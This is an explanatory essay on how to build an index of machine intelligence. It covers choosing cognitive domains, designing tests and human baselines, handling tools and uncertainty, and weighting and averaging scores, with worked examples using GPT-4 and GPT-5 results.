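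The two teams even disagree about which abilities count as human. Burnell and colleagues include controlling a body or a robot under generation, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills. Burnell and colleagues describe producing images directly as an ability that AI systems have and people lack, and they leave it for a later version, but Hendrycks and colleagues award 3 points for generating images and video. GPT-5 earned 2 of these points, half of its total for visual processing.

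Hendrycks and colleagues could score real systems immediately because their domains came with tests. Burnell and colleagues have published profiles only of hypothetical systems. When they announced their framework in March 2026, they also launched a contest to fill gaps in existing tests, with $200,000 in prizes for work on learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Three of these five have no separate score in the set by Hendrycks and colleagues. The Hendrycks set is therefore more useful for scoring a system now, while the Burnell set is a better guide to which tests are missing.

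### Sets from jobs and from AI research

A set of processes meant to show how AI might affect employment has to connect AI systems with what people do at work. In an early example, Felten and colleagues (2018) linked the benchmarks in EFF's collection of metrics to the abilities that jobs require. Tolan, Pesole and colleagues considered EFF's selection too narrow and assembled 328 benchmarks of their own in *Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (2021).

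Benchmarks and jobs rarely match directly. Few jobs involve playing Go, but playing it well requires memory, learning and planning, as many jobs do. Tolan and colleagues therefore linked benchmarks to 59 generic work tasks through 14 cognitive abilities. One table records which abilities each task requires, and another records which abilities each benchmark requires. If reading manuals and a translation benchmark both require understanding language, for example, they are connected through that ability.

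Tolan and colleagues chose the 14 by looking for abilities about as broad as the broad abilities of CHC theory. They rejected skills that were too specific, such as driving or music, and traits so general that they would affect everything else, such as general intelligence and creativity. They also excluded personality, which they consider essential in people, because a machine's developers can imitate any personality by changing the machine's goals.

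Tolan and colleagues measured the amount of AI research in each area, not how well systems performed. Some of the most active areas were visual processing, auditory processing and the control of movement, which matter for tasks that take up relatively little working time in advanced economies. A set of processes drawn from the AI research of that period would therefore have given a lot of weight to abilities that many jobs barely use.

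The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that advises its mostly wealthy member countries, published its own set in 2025. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* gives reasons for choosing abilities over tasks. Modern economies contain thousands or tens of thousands of work tasks, too many for policymakers to follow, and most tasks need several abilities that AI may affect differently. Human abilities also change slowly, so the framework should last longer than any particular benchmark.

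Three of the OECD's nine indicators concern sight and movement: vision, manipulation and robotic intelligence. The other six are language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, critical thinking (with metacognition), and memory (with learning and knowledge). Each indicator has a scale from level 1, for problems that AI has already solved, to level 5, for the full human ability. The OECD placed the AI systems of November 2024 between levels 2 and 3. Many levels have no formal tests, so experts judged the available evidence. The OECD admits that some scales compare AI with average people and others with human experts.

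Two of the OECD's nine indicators, manipulation and robotic intelligence, concern physical work, which Hendrycks and colleagues exclude. Creativity has its own scale, although Burnell and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure it objectively. Attention and speed do not have their own scales. The OECD's volumes seem to differ in the number of indicators they list. Bortolaso (2025), in *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report*, counts ten in the companion volume, with consciousness as the tenth.

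*The OECD AI exposure measure*, a later OECD working paper, compares the nine ratings with the requirements of each occupation. It finds the smallest gaps in routine information processing and administrative work, and the largest in jobs that depend on judgement and responsibility. Some occupations are most exposed to language and reasoning systems and others to robotics, so a set without manipulation and robotic intelligence would miss the second group.

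Adams, Banavar and Campbell (2016), in *I-athlon*, proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with a contest modelled on the Olympic decathlon. They described 21 possible events. Many came from established subfields of AI research, and about half involve understanding or producing images, video, sound or language. Others include planning, collaboration, imagination and adapting to the loss of a sensor. Neither memory nor attention has its own event, although both were standard subjects in psychology.

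Adams and colleagues do not claim the list is complete, and they note that some events depend on others. They want each event to draw on a few abilities at once, because otherwise a developer could win by bundling several narrow programs with a switch that picks the right one. Combining abilities suits a contest, but it makes a poor result harder to trace to a particular process.

Another way to choose the processes is to begin with a definition of intelligence. Liu and Shi (2015), in *Quantitative Analysis of Whether Machine Intelligence Can Surpass Human Intelligence*, define it as the ability to understand things and use knowledge to solve practical problems. They divide the handling of knowledge into four categories: acquiring it, mastering it, innovating with it and expressing it. The categories contain 15 subtests, such as translating, calculating, telling a story from given words and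 continuing a series of numbers.

Liu and Shi asked 20 experts in psychology to set the weights. The five innovation subtests make up 60% of the total. Liu and Shi then tested 50 search engines and 150 people in 2014. Eighteen-year-olds scored 97 out of 100, twelve-year-olds 84.5 and six-year-olds 55.5. Google scored highest among the search engines, with 26.5, but got zero on every innovation subtest.

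### How the choice changes the result

Removing innovation from Liu and Shi's scale and raising the remaining weights to total 100% gives Google a score of 66 and the six-year-olds 64. With the same answers, the six-year-olds led by 29 points on the full scale. Google's lead is too small to mean much, because some subtests consisted of a single question, but the change shows how much the comparison depended on one category.

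The scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 allow many more comparisons of this kind. In the table below, every domain in a set has the same weight, and each rise is calculated before rounding.

| Set | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten domains | 27% | 57% | 30 |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics | 60% | 97% | 37 |
| Reasoning, mathematics, auditory processing | 13% | 77% | 63 |
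| Memory storage, memory retrieval, speed | 23% | 23% | 0 |
| All domains except speed | 27% | 60% | 33 |
| The three memory domains merged into one | 29% | 65% | 36 |
| Knowledge, storage and retrieval merged into one | 24% | 60% | 37 |

On knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, GPT-4 scores 8 + 6 + 4 = 18 out of 30 points and GPT-5 scores 29. Language models have a vast amount of text from which to learn these subjects. On memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, both models score 7 out of 30, so an index restricted to these domains would have shown no progress between 2023 and 2025. These two sets give GPT-5 its highest and lowest scores on any three domains, 97% and 23%. The largest rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on any three domains is on reasoning, mathematics and auditory processing.

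Merging domains also changes the total, even though it removes nothing from the tests. GPT-5 earned 40% of the credit for working memory, none for storage and 40% for retrieval, an average of about 27%. If these become a single domain called memory, there are eight domains in all, and the average of their scores is

(90 + 100 + 100 + 70 + 27 + 40 + 60 + 30) / 8 ≈ 65%

The total rises from 57% to 65% because memory, one of GPT-5's main weaknesses, now counts for an eighth of the total instead of three-tenths. Splitting a domain, by contrast, gives its contents more influence on the total.

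The memory domains can reasonably be merged in more than one way. Burnell and colleagues count knowledge of facts as a type of memory and put working memory elsewhere. Under their classification, the merged domain would consist of knowledge, storage and retrieval, working memory would be left as it was, and GPT-5's total would be 60%. The five-point difference from the previous result comes entirely from how two abilities are classified.

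Untested processes make the result even more uncertain. Adding attention, metacognition and social cognition as three domains with the same weight as the others could change GPT-5's published score of 57% to anything from 44%, if it failed all three completely, to 67%, if it earned full marks.

Dropping a domain doesn't entirely remove its effect on the total, because the domains overlap. As Hendrycks and colleagues point out, advanced mathematics also requires reasoning, and understanding a film requires vision, hearing and working memory. A system that can't follow a film would therefore still lose points even if the set left out working memory.

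### Rules for choosing a set

The makers of an index should begin by stating its purpose, because an omission that is harmless for one use can be serious for another. Leaving out manual ability makes sense for a measure of thinking, but not for a forecast of job losses. A regulator worried about systems that manipulate people would want separate scores for persuasion and deception, which Burnell and colleagues list under social cognition and Hendrycks and colleagues don't score. The purpose also helps determine how finely to divide a process. Someone who wants to know why a system keeps forgetting instructions has good reason to split memory into several parts, but someone comparing overall breadth might not.

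The people who choose the set of processes should fix it, including how it groups related abilities, before they see any results. Ten domains allow 120 different sets of three, so anyone who chooses afterwards can report almost any figure between 23% and 97% for GPT-5 and find a respectable argument for it. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because a developer may sincerely believe that the abilities its system has are the important ones. If the set later needs changing, its makers can publish a new, dated version and recalculate the earlier scores.

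The excluded processes should be listed next to the result, with the reason for each exclusion. Readers can then tell which processes the makers consider irrelevant and which they consider important but can't yet test. Burnell and colleagues leave out speed because they doubt that it belongs among cognitive faculties, and touch and smell because they are unsure how much these matter. The exclusion of speed is likely to be permanent, but a later version may well include touch and smell. Readers who disagree with an exclusion can also estimate how much it might change the total, as in the example with three untested domains.

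Finally, the makers should recalculate the result with at least one other set that a reasonable critic might prefer, and report both figures. GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten domains, so no selection or weighting of those domains can put it behind. But the size of its lead varies widely with the selection, from 0 to 63 points across the sets of three domains. When two systems are better at different things, their order can also depend on the set, as it does for Google and the six-year-olds.

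## Testing each process

An index of machine intelligence needs a test for each process it covers. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a simple test for long-term memory storage. The tester shows the system 10 to 20 words and asks it to list them after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. To pass, the system must score at least 90% on both recall, the share of the original words that it lists, and precision, the share of its listed words that were in the original set.

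With 20 words, a system that lists 18 of them plus one wrong word has a recall of 18/20, or 90%, and a precision of 18/19, about 95%, so it passes. A system that lists all 20 plus five wrong words has perfect recall but a precision of 20/25, or 80%, so it fails. Without the precision requirement, a system could pass by listing every word in its vocabulary.

### Requirements for a test

Burnell and colleagues want each test to target a specific ability. A system might fail the word test because it couldn't read the words or never learned them, rather than because it forgot them. The tester can check by also asking for the words immediately. The problem is memory if the system lists them then but not two days later, and something else if it can't list them even then.

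Test makers should also hold out their items, which means keeping them private. If a system has seen the questions or their solutions in training, which researchers call contamination, a high score is weak evidence of how it would do on anything else. A word list is easy to protect because a computer can draw new words for every run. Reasoning puzzles take more work to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues use two private sets of Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the solver works out the rule behind a grid of shapes and fills in the missing one. For public tests, they recommend rewording the questions or using similar ones, since a system that only memorised the answers should then do worse. They usually treat a high score on a public dataset as necessary for credit but not sufficient.

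Outsiders can't judge the quality of private questions, so Burnell and colleagues want an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results.

They also ask for variety in difficulty and format. Some tasks should be easy for people but hard for machines, and others should test the limits of human ability. A quirk of one type of question can raise or lower scores, so a test should mix formats, such as multiple-choice and open questions, or text and images. A memory test could ask about a list of words, a 3,000-word story, and the names that go with several voices. But a system that can't hear would fail the questions about voices however good its memory was. Varying the format can therefore make a test less targeted, so a tester has to compare results across formats to find out which process failed.

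Google DeepMind's contest for new tests ran on Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions. According to the announcement by Burnell and colleagues, entrants could submit tests from 17 March to 16 April 2026 and try them on a range of leading AI models. The top two entries in each of the five tracks were to receive $10,000 each, and the four best overall $25,000 each. Results were due on 1 June. A month is long enough to write questions and see whether models differ on them, but it is a short time to collect scores from a representative group of people or to show that a test of attention measures attention.

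### The human baseline

Burnell and colleagues want people to take the tests under the same conditions as the machines, with the same instructions, worked examples, response format and tools. Their sample is broad to capture the range of human ability, but limited to adults with an upper secondary education because many abilities that matter in real situations develop fully only in adulthood and with schooling.

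Hendrycks and colleagues name the well-educated adult as their standard, but mostly borrow existing benchmarks and exams instead of recruiting a sample of such adults. Their standard for science is the top grade in American Advanced Placement exams, which often puts a student in about the top fifth of exam takers, who are a selected group and mostly still at school. For understanding what other people think, a system has to match the human scores on two benchmarks, 87.5% and 85.4%. The "well-educated adult" is therefore a composite of several groups. A total of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything in the test, which is a higher standard than having a degree.

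The two teams also use human scores differently. Burnell and colleagues convert a system's result into a percentile of the human sample, while Hendrycks and colleagues mostly set a pass mark. Suppose that 1,000 adults take the word test and a system remembers 14 of the 20 words. If 930 of the adults remember fewer than 14, the system is at the 93rd percentile, but it fails the test because the pass mark is 18. Few people could recall 18 of the words two days after seeing the list once, so this pass mark may be well above the level of most educated adults.

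A pass mark can also be too low. One of the common-sense tests, a set of questions about everyday physical situations, has a pass mark of 85%. A system that scored 86% would pass even if almost everyone in a human sample scored above 90%.

A pass mark also hides progress on either side of it. A system that improves from 40% to 84% gains nothing, while one that improves from 84% to 86% gains full credit. Raven's matrices are scored in three percentile bands, which reduces this problem slightly. A system gets no points below the 50th percentile, 1 point from the 50th up to the 90th, and 2 points at the 90th or above. Hendrycks and colleagues apply these bands once to puzzles in pictures and once to the same type of puzzle in words, for a maximum of 4 points. GPT-5 received 2, but the published score does not show whether it earned 1 on each version or 2 on one and none on the other.

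Percentiles keep more of this information, but they require a human study for every test, and a large one if the system is very good. In a sample of 100 people, about one is above the 99th percentile, so one unusually good participant can change the result. A sample of 1,000 would have about ten people above that level. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate.

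Pass marks can be used to score a system today, but percentiles track improvement better. An index could start with pass marks if its makers also published the raw scores, which they could convert into percentiles after testing enough people.

### Whether to allow tools

A system with web access can answer a question about a nineteenth-century battle without remembering anything about it. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that a memory test would then measure the system's ability to search. They still prefer to test a whole system with its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how a system works and its parts may not be separable. A model on its own also behaves differently from the product people use. But the same model can seem more or less intelligent depending on the software around it, as a person might with or without a calculator. They let the makers of each test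 decide, but insist that people get the same tools as the machines.

Hendrycks and colleagues give more definite rules. They switch off external tools when testing arithmetic, common sense, hallucination and long-term memory storage, among others, but allow web search for questions about current affairs. They also require memory storage to be tested in a new session. Otherwise the system could look back at its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, and the test would measure working memory.

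The simplest general rule is to allow a tool unless it performs the process being tested. A calculator is acceptable in a test of planning but not in a test of arithmetic, and web search is acceptable in a test of tool use.

This rule doesn't settle every case. Suppose a system writes the 20 words in a file of notes and opens the file two days later. Unlike a web search, this retrieves information the system chose to keep. Burnell and colleagues are interested in how well a system keeps track of information, whatever the mechanism, so they should count a built-in notes file as memory. For Hendrycks and colleagues, whether it counts depends on whether the grader considers the file an external tool. They are suspicious of workarounds such as feeding a system an enormous context, which they consider inefficient and inadequate for work that lasts weeks. The memory they have in mind might work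 by continually adjusting the numerical weights inside the model.

If a system can use a notes file during a memory test, the tester can run the test with and without the file and report both scores. If the system remembers 19 words with the file and none without it, readers can decide for themselves what to call the ability.

### The uncertainty of a score

Burnell and colleagues identify three main sources of uncertainty: the quality of the tasks, construct validity and randomness.

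The quality of the tasks depends partly on how clear the instructions are and how varied the questions are. Even good questions give an imprecise result if there are only a few of them. For example, suppose that a system can answer 70% of all possible questions of a certain type, and its test contains 40 of them chosen at random. The standard error of its score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 40) ≈ 0.07

so about 95% of such tests would produce a score between 56% and 84%. A difference of 5 points between two systems on a test of this size could easily be due to the choice of questions.

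Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the process it is named after. A reasoning test with poor construct validity might reward a large vocabulary or familiarity with one type of puzzle. Contamination also reduces construct validity, because the test then partly measures whether the system has seen the answers.

A language model can give different answers to the same question on different occasions, especially if the task has many steps. Running the test ten times and averaging the results reduces the uncertainty this variation causes. Averaging doesn't fix poor construct validity, and only adding questions can reduce the uncertainty from having few of them. A score can therefore be almost identical on every run and still be an inaccurate measure of the process.

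Human judgement also adds uncertainty to the scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote a list of task descriptions that anyone can use to assess a system by hand, and they accept that different people may arrive at different totals. For example, a system earns one point for being able to generate complicated images, such as a labelled diagram of an elephant. Two graders who disagreed about whether its diagrams were good enough would report totals one point apart. Using several graders and publishing how often they agree would show how much of a small difference between systems could come from the grading.

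### Labelling tasks that already exist

Writing a new test for every process is slow, and researchers already have a huge number of benchmark questions. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) labels each existing question with the abilities and knowledge it demands. The labelled collection is called ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels.

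Language models label each question using a set of written scales, one for each type of demand. A question's levels on all the scales form its demand profile. For example, a question asking for the capital of a little-known country might rate high on knowledge and low on reasoning, and a logic puzzle might do the reverse. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes the scales as absolute, which allows comparisons between questions from very different benchmarks. A question's level comes from the written description rather than from the scores of the models that took it, as in the Epoch Capabilities Index.

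The profiles can show what a benchmark measures. If most questions in a reasoning benchmark demand specialised knowledge and little reasoning, its name is misleading. Researchers can also compare a system's successes and failures with the questions' demand levels. A system that answers most questions up to reasoning level 3 but few at level 4 has a reasoning limit between those levels, provided the harder questions are not also harder in other ways.

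The same information can be used to predict how a system will do on a question it has never seen. A separate statistical model, called an assessor, learns from the system's past results how each demand affects its chance of success. One version uses logistic regression, which would work like this with invented weights:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(6 − 1.2 × reasoning − 0.4 × knowledge)))

For a question with a reasoning level of 4 and a knowledge level of 1, the formula predicts a 69% chance of a correct answer. With the levels swapped, it predicts 96%, so this imaginary system has more trouble with reasoning than with knowledge. An assessor needs only the labels, so unlike the Epoch Capabilities Index, it can make such a prediction for a benchmark that no model has been tested on. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* uses the labels in a similar way to estimate the risk of an error before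 a model produces its answer.

Labelling existing questions takes much less work than writing new tests, but it is limited to what those questions test. If no benchmark requires a system to remember something for two days, labels can't show whether it can. If every question that requires sustained attention also requires difficult reasoning, the results can't show which of the two caused a failure. Systems may also have seen many of ADeLe's questions in training, because they come from public benchmarks. Purpose-built tests can avoid all three problems, so labelling may be best used to cover the processes that already have plenty of varied questions and to identify those that need new tests.

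Labels also describe what a fully competent solver would need, but a particular machine may use a shortcut that avoids the demand.

### Why tests of people can mislead about machines

A small computer program from 2003 is a good example of such a shortcut. An undergraduate wrote it in a quarter of a semester. It had about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words, and it scored above the human average of 100 on some IQ tests. Dowe and Hernandez Orallo describe it in their reply to the psychologist Douglas Detterman, who proposed in 2011 that computers should take IQ tests.

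The program could handle only a few types of question. It looked for simple rules in series of numbers, such as adding 3 each time (7, 10, 13, 16) or doubling (3, 6, 12, 24), and used the word list to find a beginning or ending that would complete several words. For other types of question, its creators gave it the score expected from guessing. It did well because IQ tests reuse a few formats, and it could pass tests that its programmers had not seen.

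In people, performance on number series is a good indicator of many other abilities. It correlates strongly with the g factor, the general factor common to scores on different cognitive tests. These correlations justify using a short test to draw conclusions about a person's general reasoning, but they come from human populations and need not hold for machines. One program was good at number series but could do almost nothing else. IQ tests also leave out abilities that nearly everyone has but that a machine can't be assumed to have.

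Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argue that psychologists can't solve this by calculating new averages and correlations for machines, because there is no natural population of machines to sample. A programmer can even build a machine that fails all the easy questions and passes the hard ones. They also don't want testers to select only the questions that machines get wrong. Such a test would work like a CAPTCHA, the distorted text or picture puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. It would separate people from the machines available at the time, and would need replacing as soon as machines improved.

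They prefer tests whose content and difficulty come from mathematical theory. An earlier test of this type, the C-test, based the difficulty of each series on the length of the shortest program that could generate it. But the 960-line program also scored slightly better than people on the C-test. A precise definition of difficulty therefore doesn't guarantee construct validity, and neither do the demand levels in ADeLe.

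The 2003 program's success shows that evidence about a test's validity in people can't simply be transferred to machines. It doesn't show that modern language models' scores are meaningless, because these models can handle far more types of question than the program could. Researchers still have to check, for example, whether systems that do well on number series can also find the rule behind a set of pictures or the results of an experiment. Hendrycks and colleagues partly accept this. They count Raven's matrices as evidence of abstract reasoning, but not of overall intelligence, because the correlations found in people may not hold for AI.

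### What a right answer leaves open

About four decades ago, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished between weak and strong equivalence, a distinction that is now standard in philosophy and psychology. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they produce the same output for every input, and strongly equivalent if they also follow the same step-by-step procedure, built from the same basic operations. For example, a calculator that multiplies and one that looks up stored answers are only weakly equivalent.

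A test that counts right answers can provide evidence only of weak equivalence, and not much of it, since two people who both score 70% on a digit-memory test may make different mistakes. One might tend to swap neighbouring digits while the other forgets the middle of the list. Psychologists use such patterns of mistakes to work out how people do a task.

Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, applied this approach to AI agents. They chose 30 tasks, mostly from cognitive psychology, covering memory, perception, decision-making, planning and reasoning. Each took less than a minute. They recruited 100 people online and kept the data from 97. They also ran each of three AI models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) through all the tasks 50 times. The agents used the same web pages as the people, but worked from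 screenshots.

For every task, the researchers recorded one measure of performance, such as accuracy, and several measures of how the person or agent approached the task. In a gambling task, these included whether a player stayed with a choice after a win and switched after a loss. In a card-sorting task, they recorded whether a player kept using a rule after it stopped working.

The agents performed about as well as people on 13 of the 30 tasks. For each task, Rmus and colleagues then trained one classifier to tell people from agents using the performance measure and another using the process measures. They report each classifier's accuracy as an AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen person as more human than a randomly chosen agent. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

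| Tasks | AUC from performance | AUC from process measures |
|---|---|---|
| 13 tasks with similar performance | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 17 tasks with different performance | 0.80 | 0.87 |

On the 13 tasks, performance was almost useless for telling people from agents, but the process measures worked well.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage of process measures. The classifier had several process measures for each task but only one measure of performance, so the process measures gave it more information. Some differences, such as the order of clicks, may come from how an agent operates a web page rather than how it thinks. The 150 agent runs also came from only three models, and the classifier could have learned those models' habits. Three of the paper's four authors work for the company Proof of Human, and the aim was to detect machines, not to measure their intelligence.

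Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, look at patterns in the answers themselves. They gave 50 AI models 258 experiments from 100 published papers, mostly on common-sense reasoning. Many of the questions have no correct answer. For example, a model might have to judge how much blame someone deserves for an accident to which several people contributed. A model's score depends on how closely its answers follow those of human participants.

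For each experiment, Wu and colleagues calculate R², the square of the correlation between the average human answers and the model's average answers. The highest scores were 0.59 for text experiments, 0.58 for images and 0.43 for video. To estimate how high a score could reasonably be, they compared one half of the human participants with the other, which gave 0.93, 0.95 and 0.92 after a correction for the smaller groups. They also repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants, whose answers matched the original ones more closely (0.84) than Gemini 3.1 Pro's did (0.62).

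R² ignores some differences between people's ratings and a model's. If people gave three characters average blame ratings of 20, 50 and 80, and a model gave them 40, 55 and 70, the R² would be 1 even though the model's ratings were much closer together. Wu and colleagues therefore also compare the full spread of answers, and the models fall short of the human standard on that comparison too.

The published experiments could have been in the models' training data. To check for this, the researchers showed models the materials from 175 papers or experiments and asked for the title of the source paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro named 29 correctly, but whether it named a paper correctly was not significantly related to how well it matched the human answers. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since a model might have learned from a paper's results without being able to recall its title.

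This design gives a more detailed comparison than a count of right answers, because a model also has to reproduce human disagreements and mistakes. It still measures only outputs. A low score also doesn't necessarily mean low ability, since a system with better judgement than people would match them less closely. Wu and colleagues doubt that this explains their results. In the 11 experiments that reported accuracy, people averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But those are only 11 of the 258 experiments, and most of the others have no correct answers to check against. The results are therefore best read as a measure of how closely models resemble people, and belong in a separate column from ability scores.

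### Whether to score the process itself

Richardson and colleagues go further in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*. They argue that intelligence consists of the activity of attempting, failing and revising, and that a finished answer is only a trace of it. Pylyshyn's strong equivalence is too demanding for them, because a brain and a computer are unlikely to use the same algorithm. They instead call two systems strongly equivalent if they share seven features of problem solving, even if each carries them out in its own way:

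- producing and revising several attempts
- returning to a problem over time and building on earlier work
- tolerating uncertainty instead of settling on an answer too soon
- changing course in response to the material
- deciding which problems are worth solving
- answering to other people's objections
- being changed by the work

They propose to score these features in a "process audit", using a person's spoken thoughts and the record of a machine's steps. In one test, the solver receives a problem with too little information for a single answer, and the grader notes whether it realises this. In another, someone disputes the solver's answer halfway through, and the grader notes whether it responds to the objection or simply gives in. A solver with a worse answer could score higher if its process was fuller.

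One argument for testing each process is that a system can score well on its answers while using a fragile method. Richardson and colleagues cite Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million human choices from psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices well, even in some new tasks. But it often makes the same predictions after researchers remove the instructions or make them misleading, which suggests that it doesn't use their meaning.

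Burnell and colleagues took the opposite position earlier in 2026, and their framework covers only what a system accomplishes. On this view, a system that solves a problem correctly at the first attempt should not lose points for having nothing to revise. The approach also avoids relying on the reasoning that a language model writes down, which Richardson and colleagues acknowledge is often an unreliable record of how the model reached its answer.

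However, Burnell and colleagues are not entirely neutral about how a system reaches its answer. They say that automatic pattern matching would not normally count as reasoning. But if pattern matching is good enough to produce the right answers, a test that checks only the answers can't distinguish it from reasoning.

Testers can resolve much of the disagreement by changing the conditions and looking at the new answers. If they suspect that a system ignores its instructions, they can alter the instructions and see whether the answers change appropriately. Noticing that a question has no single answer is also an accomplishment, and Hendrycks and colleagues already include such questions in their reading tests. These tests reveal something about the process without requiring access to it, and they penalise a shortcut only if it produces wrong answers. It is still disputed whether a system that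 passed every test by a method quite unlike a person's would lack something, but the answer would not change its score on an index of what systems can do.

Scoring the process would also give developers a new target. Rmus and colleagues tested how easily a model could learn to imitate human process measures. They trained openly available models on people's choices in three tasks, and in one version added a penalty for behaving differently from people:

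penalty = Σ wₖ ((fₖ − μₖ) / σₖ)²

Here fₖ is the model's value for process measure k, μₖ and σₖ are the human average and standard deviation, and wₖ is the weight of that measure. The penalty is zero when the model matches the human average on every measure.

The trained models were an average of 0.22 standard deviations from people on these measures, compared with 1.36 for GPT-5 without such training. On a task they had not been trained on, the gap rose to 0.66, no better than the 0.62 for models trained only on people's choices. The models had learned to imitate the measures for a particular task but had not become more human-like in general. An index that scored process measures would therefore need to keep some of its tasks private, as other tests do with their questions, so that models could not be trained on them.

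## Combining the scores

Reducing process scores to a single figure requires choosing a common scale, a weight for each process, and a rule for combining the scores. The formula for I(t) adds the weighted scores. Addition is a compensatory rule, meaning that strength in one process can offset weakness in another.

### A common scale

Two scores can both run from 0 to 100 and still measure improvement in different units. In the set by Hendrycks and colleagues, moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately earns 1 point, half as much as all of calculus. Nobody has shown that learning the first represents half as much progress as learning the second. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, separates this problem from whether one score may offset another, and points out that equal weights don't solve it.

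Percentiles of a human sample give every score the same kind of meaning, but equal steps in percentile rank don't reflect equal gains in the underlying score. If people's scores follow a bell curve, moving from the 89th to the 99th percentile takes more than four times as large a gain as moving from the 50th to the 60th.

### Equal weights and the alternatives

Hendrycks and colleagues weight each domain at 10% to favour breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable. Equal weights are easy to understand, and a developer can't tune them to suit a particular system. Anyone who proposes different weights has to defend ten numbers, usually with little evidence.

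Equal weighting has a weakness, because whoever divides cognition into domains also sets the weights. Merging the three memory domains into one, for example, raises GPT-5's score from 57% to 65%. CHC theory separates abilities because people's scores on them vary partly independently, but that is not evidence that the abilities matter equally.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights treat very different failures as equivalent. A slow system can still learn and reason, but one that can't store anything new can't build on its experience. Reynolds proposes weights of the form

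wᵢ = λgᵢ + (1 − λ)sᵢ

where gᵢ reflects how closely ability i is related to the g factor in people, sᵢ is a judgement of how much other abilities depend on it, and λ lies between 0.6 and 0.9. Both sets of values add up to 1. Reynolds would eventually add evidence from experiments on AI systems, such as weakening one component and measuring how far the others fall.

One illustrative set of weights gives 14% to reasoning, 13% each to knowledge and mathematics, 12% each to working memory and to reading and writing, 8% each to visual and auditory processing, 7% each to memory storage and retrieval, and 6% to speed. With these weights, GPT-4 scores 30% and GPT-5 scores 64%. GPT-5's total is higher than with equal weights, even though it has no memory storage, the failure Reynolds uses to criticise equal weights. Storage counts for 7% instead of 10%, so failing it lowers the total by less. If storage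 is essential, it needs either a much larger weight or a rule that prevents other scores from making up for a failure in storage.

A process's influence on comparisons also depends on how much its scores vary between systems, not only on its weight. If every system scores 40% for memory retrieval, retrieval adds the same 4 points to every total and can't affect the ranking. Memory storage, retrieval and speed make up 30% of the weight but add nothing to GPT-5's lead over GPT-4, because both models score the same on each.

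### A family of averages

The ordinary average belongs to a family called generalized means. For n scores with equal weights,

M_p = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The number p controls how much a high score can offset a low one. At p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean, the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the scores. At p = −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, n divided by the sum of the reciprocals 1/xᵢ. As p decreases without limit, the result approaches the lowest score.

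The table applies these rules to three sets of scores from the United Nations Development Programme's *Training Material for Producing National Human Development Reports* (2015).

| Scores | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three sets have the same ordinary average, 0.50. When p is below 1, the more uneven sets score lower, while the even set scores 0.50 for every value of p.

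The value of p also determines how much a gain in a weak process counts relative to a gain in a strong one. For small changes, a point in the weak process counts as much as (strong score / weak score)^(1 − p) points in the strong one. Suppose a system scores 25 in one process and 100 in another. A point in the weaker process then counts as much as 1 point in the stronger at p = 1, 2 at p = 0.5, 4 at p = 0 and 16 at p = −1. Someone who finds it hard to choose p directly may find it easier to decide which of these ratios seems fair.

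UNDP faced this choice with its Human Development Index (HDI), which compares countries on health, education and living standards. The HDI used an arithmetic mean from 1990 until 2010, when UNDP switched to a geometric mean so that a high income could no longer fully make up for a short life expectancy. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, calls the switch arguably the most significant measurement innovation in that year's report. UNDP still uses the geometric mean, according to its *Human Development Index* page.

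Critics complained that the change made Africa look much worse than it should. In *What the New HDI Tells Us About Africa*, published by NYU DRI, a development institute at New York University, a defender of the new index replied that people should judge a method by its principles and not by which region it favours. A critic answered in NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) that perfect substitution had been a flaw, but that the geometric mean brought new problems and another formula would have fixed the flaw more transparently. Rejecting the arithmetic mean is therefore not enough to justify the geometric mean.

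The switch also made the zero of each scale more important. The HDI scores life expectancy on a scale from 20 to 85 years. Raising the maximum multiplies every country's health score by the same factor, which leaves their order under a geometric mean unchanged. Raising the minimum reduces the scores of countries with low life expectancy by a larger proportion, so it can change the order. UNDP therefore looks for minimums that are natural zeros or levels needed for subsistence. It chose 20 years because a society with a life expectancy below the typical age of reproduction would die out.

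### Fourati's measure

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) applies the same reasoning to the scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Fourati objects that, with an arithmetic mean, a system could look general while completely failing at reasoning or memory. In people, reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on lasting memory. The weakest part of an engineered system can also limit the whole. Fourati concludes that general intelligence requires "coherent sufficiency", or adequate ability in every essential domain.

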